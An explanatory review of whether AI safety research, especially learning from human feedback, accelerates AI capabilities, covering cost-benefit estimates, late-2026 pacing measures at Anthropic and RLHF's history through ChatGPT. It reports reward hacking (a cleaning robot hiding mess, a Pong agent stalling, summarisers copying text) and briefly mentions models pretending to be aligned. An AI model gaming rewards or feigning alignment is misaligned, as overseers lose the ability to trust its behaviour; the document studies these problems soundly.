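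C is also open to dispute. Some researchers think alignment results must build on one another in sequence, while capabilities researchers can work in parallel. If so, hiring more safety researchers would not make up for lost months, and C could be far above 10. The commenter rejected this view for lack of evidence. The formula also depends on the assumption that safety work improves safety. If it doesn't, the work is a waste whatever its externalities, and the commenter suspected that many arguments about externalities are really about whether the work improves safety.

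### The case for restraint

The post contains no such calculation. Its premise is that if unaligned AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, speeding up public progress towards it is obviously bad. This may sometimes be necessary, but the case for it should be overwhelming.

One reason the post gives is that progress compounds. AI progress looks exponential until a line of research is exhausted, so a small push early on could bring the first lethal system much closer. Critics in the comments pointed out that exponential growth does not have this effect. Suppose that capability doubles every 12 months and that a discovery raises it by 1 per cent. Every later level of capability then arrives earlier by

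12 × log₂(1.01) ≈ 0.17 months,

or about five days. The answer is the same whether the discovery comes ten years before the dangerous level or one year before. The absolute gap in capability keeps growing, but the gap in time does not.

Compounding matters more if growth is faster than exponential, as it might be once AI systems help to improve AI. One commenter suggested a hyperbolic model. In its simplest form, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capability, and capability approaches infinity at a definite date. A 1 per cent gain in capability cuts the time left before that date by about 1 per cent, which is 36 days if ten years remain and less than four days if one year remains. Early acceleration could therefore lose more time than the same gain made later, but the post gives no evidence that AI progress has followed such a curve.

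The post also warns that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own. This is a fair objection to a researcher who considers only one paper, but not to Christiano's estimate, because his figure of less than 1 per cent is already the total for all safety researchers.

A stronger reason for restraint is that any group can advance capabilities without the others' agreement. Suppose ten groups independently consider publishing a discovery that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A group that is convinced by the arguments for publishing should therefore treat the other nine groups' hesitation as evidence that it may be mistaken.

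The post adds that money, prestige and excitement all favour capabilities work, so people will find arguments for it more readily than arguments against it. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind did not recognise these incentives there, and said alignment researchers were more likely to feel uneasy about contributing to a catastrophe or to face social pressure to avoid capabilities work. How strong the incentive argument is probably depends on where someone works, but the danger from groups acting alone exists even if they all have good motives.

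Another objection is that counting heads understates the influence of safety researchers. In the discussion with Christiano, one participant suggested that safety researchers supply some of AI's most valuable ideas, because more of them think seriously about very powerful systems and look for designs more interesting than larger networks. The participant's main example was Christiano's own early work on human feedback. Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many interesting ideas, but thought these were mostly irrelevant to progress. He argues that the field has consistently overvalued clever ideas and undervalued paying for larger models. To the extent that people concerned about safety have accelerated AI, he thinks they did so almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He considers this a deliberate advance in capabilities, not a side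 effect of safety research.

Both could be partly right, because a low average can include a few very influential projects. Suppose that 99 safety projects out of 100 have a B of 10 per cent and the other has a B of 1,000 per cent. The average is only about 20 per cent. With A at 10 per cent and C at 10, the harm from all 100 projects together is a fifth of their benefit, while the harm from the one exception is ten times its benefit. A low average would then be a good reason not to discourage safety research in general, but it would do little to justify pursuing an idea that looks likely to change how everyone builds AI.

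### Slowing down now and speeding up later

Some of the harm from acceleration may be temporary. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argues that if safety researchers avoid making models more useful, people will underestimate AI for longer. This leaves an overhang, a gap between what people could already do with AI and what they actually do, which they might close quickly once they notice it. Progress will be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt. Spending could follow the same pattern. If the largest training runs cost $1 billion when transformative AI comes within reach, companies may be able to increase their spending tenfold in a short time. Christiano thinks it would be significantly better if the runs already cost $10 billion by then, because there would be less room for a sudden jump.

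His argument also depends on when safety research is most productive. He expects the great majority of effective work to happen once AI systems are close to being dangerous, because only then can researchers study realistic examples of problems such as a model that pretends to be aligned. Slowing progress early and speeding it up later would therefore replace some of the most productive research time with less productive time. Christiano estimated that, in expectation, these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding human feedback research. If they cancelled 80 per cent of it, a project that brought forward today's progress by ten days would do as much harm as two days of lasting acceleration, and X would be a fifth of its original size.

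*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* responds that closing an overhang requires discovering capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For a few years, this technique was little known outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game. After it became widely known, companies trained models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. The post claims that the delay between discovery and general use drastically slowed progress, but it offers no measurement, and a commenter questioned the claim.

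Another commenter argued that closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody else is almost certain to close it eventually and closing it early has no lasting effect on later capabilities. For example, powerful AI might be exactly ten years away, and pressing a button might complete five years of capabilities research at once, followed by five years without progress. The arrival date would not change, but safety researchers would have five years to study much better models. In reality, impressive models attract investment, and people who use them for longer find new ways to improve them. If the overhang were the only thing delaying powerful AI, closing it would just make the danger arrive sooner. The commenter concluded that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from shorter timelines.

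Neither side has measured how far later progress would cancel out a delay. But by Christiano's reasoning, the argument must get weaker as dangerous systems get closer. He wrote that an extra week mattered little in 2018 because few people were doing anything to reduce the risk. Once the late, productive period has begun, a week of acceleration takes away some of the time the argument was meant to protect.

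### Delays and acceleration in late 2026

That period may already have begun. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The twofold estimate applies mainly to well-defined tasks and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

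In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. Such acceleration would be a capabilities externality of safety research, and Anthropic judged it serious enough to justify withholding much of the evidence for an important finding about risk. The redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, so they are weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety alone.

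At the end of November, Anthropic's head published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He acknowledges that leading the industry helps Anthropic spread good practices but "also accelerates the field", and argues that companies should slow down without stopping. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

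As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that legislation require 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a precipice.

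The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Other research at Anthropic continues during the delay, so most of the time is not lost. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the effect of waiting periods on the arrival of superintelligence. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to one model after another:

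| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout the takeoff, the stage when AI rapidly improves AI. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

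These estimates can be compared with Christiano's figure of less than four days a year for all safety research. Anthropic's training delay recovers about that much time, and a lasting 14-day wait recovers several times more. The comparison is loose because Christiano made his estimate before AI assistance had such a large effect on research. Still, it suggests that a company's decisions about training and using its models affect timelines far more than a typical safety team's choice of a project with slightly lower externalities.

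### The price of a month

A small acceleration can still do a lot of harm if each day is valuable enough. Christiano's X compares units of progress that take similar labour, while C in the commenter's formula compares months of progress. If the whole field is ten times the size of its safety part, the labour that advances safety by a month advances capabilities by only about a tenth of a month, so X is roughly A × C. With A at 10 per cent, the ambitious project in the earlier table ranks first if C is 10 (X = 1), the mixed project ranks first if C is 50 (X = 5), and only the cautious project is worth doing if C is 120 (X = 12).

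There are good reasons to think C has risen, as the commenter expected. By late 2026 companies were improving their security and politicians were debating laws on frontier AI, both of which take time. Christiano also seems to consider acceleration much more harmful than he did in 2023. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and argued that the leading companies should pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets. He was talking about deliberate capabilities work, so the interview doesn't show that he now worries about the side effects of safety research.

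AI assistance for safety researchers makes a month more valuable, but it raises the value of a month's worth of safety progress equally. C is the ratio of the two, so it rises only if other preparations become more important relative to safety research. How much time people need also matters. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If Amodei is right, a few days are a larger share of the time needed, and each day is probably worth more.

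Nobody has estimated C well enough to say whether it is now 20 or 200. For many projects, this uncertainty does not affect the decision. A project with ten units of safety and a tenth of a unit of acceleration scores 9.9 when X is 1 and 8 when X is 20. A team can therefore estimate its spillover first and debate X only if the spillover is large.

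## How learning from human feedback went from safety problem to commercial product

Learning from human feedback, usually called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), is the safety project whose spillover people have argued about most. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In RLHF, the reward comes from a learned model of people's preferences. The idea was on a list of open safety problems in 2016 and was used in ChatGPT by 2022. An overlapping group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, did most of the work.

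### An open problem in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five research problems behind accidents in machine learning, which it defines as unintended harmful behaviour. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way that defeats its designer's purpose. For example, an office-cleaning robot, the paper's running example, can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

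Another of the problems, scalable oversight, arises when people can judge a result properly but it's impractical to do so often. The best reward for the robot might be how happy its user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. But training requires a reward for every attempt, so designers fall back on an easily measured signal such as visible dirt, which makes reward hacking easier. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward from a small number of real evaluations, and using its predictions the rest of the time. They proposed a toy experiment in which an agent learns Atari games from a few direct reward signals. They also warned that an agent might exploit a learned reward function that gives absurdly high values to some inputs.

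Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, had been writing about this approach since 2015. He explains why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take highly rated actions. The alternative was to write a formula for human values, or for some property such as having little impact. He expected the simple version to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it.

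Christiano was more interested in elaborate schemes for overcoming these difficulties, but they too depended on learning from expensive human judgements. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought this kind of learning was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might later go wrong. He worked on the basic method partly to get people working on its flaws. Others in the field were also interested in learned rewards. The 2018 research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* is built around them, and treats scalable oversight as a narrower version of the alignment problem it sets out to solve.

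### How the method works

For language models, the method has three steps:

1. A model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a person, called a labeller, picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices. It takes a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score, r.
3. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the original model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

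In the second step, the reward model's error on a single comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the reply the labeller preferred and y₂ is the other one. The function σ turns the difference between the two replies' scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers y₁. This is the formula Daniels-Koch and Freedman started from to model a teacher's choice, but with the teacher's reliability fixed at 1.

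Suppose a user asks why the sea has tides, and the reward model scores reply A at 1.5 and reply B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the labeller chooses A, and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the labeller chooses B. Training moves the scores in proportion to how wrong the prediction was, so a choice of B has nearly three times the effect of a choice of A. If training on the choice of B changes the scores to 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B, the predicted probability of B rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction or the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

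In the third step, the model's reward for a reply is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to reply y, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty stops the model from settling on a single kind of answer. It also keeps its replies similar to those the reward model has seen, since the scores are less trustworthy for anything very different.

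The best possible model under this reward gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/λ). If replies A and B started out equally likely and have scores of 1.5 and 0.5, A becomes about 2.7 times as likely as B when λ is 1, 7.4 times when λ is 0.5, and 22,000 times when λ is 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore turn a slight preference into near certainty, even if the reward model is wrong about which reply people prefer.

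### Games and simulated robots

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered starting with simulated feedback. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports the resulting experiments, in which people watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better behaviour. The experiments used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. The agents began untrained, so there was no original model for them to stay close to.

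On eight tasks with simulated robots, the agents needed only 700 comparisons to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents improved substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert. On the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than training a standard algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. All the results with human feedback come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

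The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. For an Atari game, they estimated the cost at about $25 for computing and $36 for human labour at the American minimum wage. These figures were strong evidence against the objection that human feedback was too expensive, at least for tasks a person can judge at a glance.

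The experiments also produced a case of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

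### From robots to summaries

Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by the first half of 2018. He built an early prototype in 2017 with Alec Radford's help, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year and considered language the most important area for this work, started a larger team in 2018.

That team published its first results the next year. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time when the aim was cheerful text, and 86 per cent when it was vivid description.

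The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 of the labellers' choices, the model became what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time when summarising posts from the website Reddit, and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its output to summaries written by people, by 96 to 4 per cent for the posts and 84 to 16 per cent for the news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries.

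Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for why the labellers had rewarded copying, which taught the model to do something the researchers did not want. The first was that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers found 26 of 30 summaries accurate for the posts and 29 of 30 for the news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. The second was that copying is quick to check, so labellers in a hurry may have favoured it.

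Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set out to fix the labelling. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

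A model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained with the method, using about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to those by the posts' own authors 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries. Part of the improvement came from the models learning to write longer summaries. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on feedback, adjusting for length reduced the preference by about five points, to around 65 per cent.

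Stiennon and colleagues said they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. A summariser that makes up facts does little harm and is easy to catch, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. But their main result was a way to get better output from a smaller model, which is valuable to anyone who sells access to models.

### InstructGPT and the move into production

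In Christiano's account, the summarisation paper improved the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members of the safety team then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe eventually led this effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work, and Jan Leike took over the original team. Lowe and Leike both led the project that followed, and Christiano co-authored its paper.

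That project produced InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. In one example they chose to show the effect of their training, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT started telling the story.

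About 40 contractors provided the feedback, mostly on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and then used it for reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts.

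In the best-known result, labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many. The prompts were of the kind that customers submit, and GPT-3's main fault on these was often that it did not do what the user asked. Labellers could therefore prefer the smaller model even though it had no more knowledge than the larger one.

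At equal size, the preferences were:

| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT compared with | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate the contractors' answers | 73% |

The last comparison comes closest to showing what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, since both models had learned from the written answers. The first comparison also includes the effect of those answers.

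The extra reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in aligning existing models was a better use of money than training larger ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. Whether this counts as a capability gain depends on whether capability means what a model has learned or what people can get out of it, a distinction that also arose with honesty.

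Safety improved unevenly. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but did no better without that request and much worse when asked for toxic text. It was no less biased than GPT-3. During training, the researchers had put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm, and the models usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful.

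The researchers also measured the alignment tax, which is the performance developers lose or the extra expense they take on to make a system aligned. At first, training on feedback made the models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which it predicted ordinary text, removed most of the loss and raised the common-sense score above GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax for safety reasons, because companies might otherwise choose unaligned models that performed better. Lowering the tax also made the method more attractive commercially.

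In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which developers build its models into their own software. Early versions had been available there for about a year. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

### Two models and a chatbot

The models customers used differed from the ones in the paper. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had trained them on the same human feedback data but with a "slightly different" method. Many people overlooked this and assumed that text-davinci-002, then a leading model on the API, had been trained with RLHF. The online post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects the mistake, which its author had helped to spread by blaming RLHF for some of the model's odd behaviour.

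OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model-generated answers that labellers had rated seven out of seven. It trained the next version, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), as in the InstructGPT paper. Both models learned from human judgements, but only text-davinci-003 fits the usual definition of RLHF, because text-davinci-002 was trained without reinforcement learning.

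Comparing the two therefore helps estimate what the reinforcement learning step added, though the comparison is imperfect. Leike said that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models, and that probably very few came from models trained only to predict text. Some may have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case text-davinci-002 could have acquired the effects of RLHF by imitating those answers. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions.

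Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-003 with the older text-davinci-002 on several tasks. Scale had supplied OpenAI with human feedback, so it had an interest in the result. In one task, the models classified 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four solved examples, the older model was right 91.6 per cent of the time and the newer one 87.2 per cent, a difference of 11 reviews that could be due to chance. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30 per cent higher than the older one's, and about as good as the older one's with examples. These results resemble those for InstructGPT, since the gain was largest when the prompt gave the model the least help. The newer model was also much better at writing rhyming poems, and its answers were about 65 per cent longer.

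OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 in the same week in November 2022 that it launched ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. OpenAI (2022) said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with small changes in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, sometimes with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to train a reward model, and OpenAI repeated the process several times.

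ChatGPT also differed from the original GPT-3 in that it started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series, could hold a conversation, and was free for anyone to use on a website. OpenAI thanked Lowe, Leike and Ouyang, among others, for their work on it. It also thanked John Schulman, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* six years earlier.

Some of the problems from the earlier experiments persisted in ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that it was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also sometimes gave plausible but false answers. One reason was that reinforcement learning had no source of truth, only a prediction of what people would prefer. A labeller who cannot tell that an answer is wrong may reward it, which is a version of the oversight problem the method was meant to address.

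### Human feedback in current training

Developers have since changed or replaced almost every part of this process. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers train language models after the initial text-prediction stage. In 2022 and 2023, the standard recipe was InstructGPT's, which combined answers written by people, a reward model and reinforcement learning. By 2024, the published recipes for models such as Llama 3 and Tülu 3 had moved towards direct preference optimization (DPO), followed by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Companies that kept their models closed used many rounds of RLHF.

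DPO still learns from comparisons, but *InstructionCP* (2024) lists it among the methods that do not need a separately learned reward function. It relies on the formula for the best possible model given earlier. Rearranging that formula gives the difference in reward between two replies as

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = λ log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − λ log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)).

Developers can substitute the right-hand side into the reward model's loss and train the language model directly. In the tides example, λ is 0.5 and the two replies started out equally likely. If the model came to favour A by 7.4 to 1, the implied difference in reward would be 0.5 × log 7.4 ≈ 1, the same as before. DPO therefore has one step fewer than RLHF but still uses human preferences.

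AI feedback replaces the human labeller with a model. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that has a model read a conversation and two possible replies, then give the letter of the reply that better satisfies a chosen principle, regardless of the replies' other qualities. This makes comparisons much cheaper, but any mistakes in the judging model's preferences or knowledge can pass to the model trained on its answers.

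The larger change came with rewards that a program could calculate automatically. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests. Lambert and Timbers describe large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning as the central part of training from 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1. By 2026, some developers were training many specialist models and then using them as teachers for a single model, which is called multi-teacher distillation.

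Human feedback, once the main method of turning a text predictor into an assistant, is therefore now one of several sources of training signal. Checkable rewards supply the source of truth that ChatGPT's training lacked, but only for tasks where a program can recognise a good answer, such as code that can be run against a test suite. To assess whether a letter of condolence is tactful, developers still need people's judgements or a model that imitates them.

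## The dispute over the net effect of human feedback research

Hardly anyone disputes that learning from human feedback made language models more useful, or that people worried about AI risk did much of the early work. The dispute is over whether this work made the world safer. The fullest argument took place in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his part in the research, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged him in the comments.

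### Whether the criterion would have ruled it out

In the Pragmatic AI Safety posts, Hendrycks and Woodside argue that preference learning often fails the capabilities-externality test. The model usually learns which of two outputs a user likes better for a particular task, such as summarising a text, though researchers may describe this as teaching it human values. Companies had collected judgements like these for years to improve translation, advertising and search. People also prefer smarter models, especially when they rate usefulness, so training a model to please them partly trains it to be more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside also doubt the safety benefit, because preferences can be inconsistent, ill-considered and tied to a situation, and so may be a poor guide in a world that AI has changed.

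Later evidence supports the claim about smarter models, since the more capable chat models in the safetywashing study also tended to do better on MT-Bench. But Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022, after OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default model, so they were explaining a known result. It's less clear what a researcher would have concluded from the test in 2017.

A team filling in an X-Risk Sheet for the first experiments with games and simulated robots would have had to tick the box for general goals, which include helpfulness and sequential decision making. Benchmark scores would have suggested little advance in capabilities, because the agents mostly did no better than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The externality was in tasks like the backflip, for which nobody had a reward function or an earlier score to compare against. InstructGPT's results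 were also mixed, since it was far more helpful than GPT-3 but at first did worse on some standard tests. In both cases, the sheet's written questions would have revealed more about the externality than the benchmark scores.

Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that researchers model human values instead of preferences about tasks. They call this machine ethics, and suggest teaching models the considerations that many moral theories share, such as wellbeing, autonomy, promises and the wrongness of lying. They expect smaller externalities because ethical theories contain much less information about how to do ordinary tasks than a large set of user ratings. One eventual use would be a "moral parliament", in which components representing different moral views jointly assess an AI system's decisions and refer uncertain cases to people.

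Chat models' scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, correlated slightly more strongly with capability than their MT-Bench scores did, which counts against part of this proposal. Training a model on ethics may not improve its mathematics, so the harm argument need not apply. But if larger models gain moral knowledge anyway, the redundancy argument does apply. Getting a model to act on what it knows is harder, and developers need some kind of training signal to do it.

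In human feedback training, labellers can compare two replies for honesty or harmfulness as well as for usefulness. OpenAI chose to put helpfulness first in the data it used to train InstructGPT, and the algorithm did not require this. The criterion is therefore easier to apply to what OpenAI asked its labellers to reward than to the method itself. Still, if a team publishes the method in order to make models honest, companies can also use it to make their models popular.

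Christiano thinks it is unwise to delay AI by refusing to make it better at doing what people want. He says RLHF does not seem to increase the capabilities that directly affect risk, and speeds up progress only indirectly, by making AI systems more useful. He compares avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. But he doesn't count all RLHF research as safety research. He wants researchers to argue in each case that their work addresses an important alignment failure. Hendrycks and Woodside could easily accept this requirement.

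### How much it sped AI up

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he considered almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable, but Habryka turned out to be counting AI spending inside large companies. Habryka guessed that total investment for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with an increase of that size.

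To defend the figure, Habryka assumed that investment varies from year to year by about half of its total, and that about half of this variation depends on which products succeed. On these assumptions, the success of products accounts for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 20 per cent of the lower amount or 8 per cent of the higher one. He thought this was reasonable for by far the most successful AI product in years. After learning how fast its audience had grown, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

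Christiano had objected that many other things influenced investment, such as GPT-3, the decisions of Google's leaders and the existence of OpenAI. He argued that if each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation they were supposed to explain. He later qualified this objection, because the variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but their effect sizes do not add up in the same way. If annual investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is 100² = 10,000, in units of billions squared. A hundred independent causes could each contribute 10² = 100 to this, so each could typically move investment by $10 billion.

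Another commenter pointed out that the counterfactual effects of separate causes can add up to more than the total effect. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, the company's existence depended on each of them. The existence of many other causes is therefore a poor reason to reject Habryka's figure.

The figure for total investment is also doubtful. One commenter calculated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion a year on AI, each could pay for about 55,000 people and their equipment, although their total workforces were only around 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more realistic. In that case, $10 billion would be a fifth of their spending, so either ChatGPT mattered much more than Christiano allowed or the $10 billion estimate was too high.

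Christiano and Habryka also had to convert money into time. Their estimates of how much sooner powerful AI would arrive were:

| Cause | Whose estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more AI investment in a single year | Christiano | less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more total AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
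| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days |

Habryka's range for the release of ChatGPT is four to eight times as high as Christiano's. Much of the gap comes from Habryka's belief that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building very powerful AI than most AI spending does. He guessed that it would shorten timelines three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by this factor gives three to ten weeks.

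Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, which can add a lot to the average effect. For example, a 5 per cent chance of bringing powerful AI forward by two years adds about five weeks. Neither he nor Christiano had data for these conversions, which depend on factors such as how quickly extra spending stops producing extra progress.

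Habryka and Christiano disagreed even more about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. Habryka put the share at half or more, which implies an effect of at least 4 to 8 weeks from RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. If we attribute a tenth of the effect to RLHF, for illustration, his estimate for the release implies that RLHF accounted for less than three days. The two positions then differ by a factor of ten or more.

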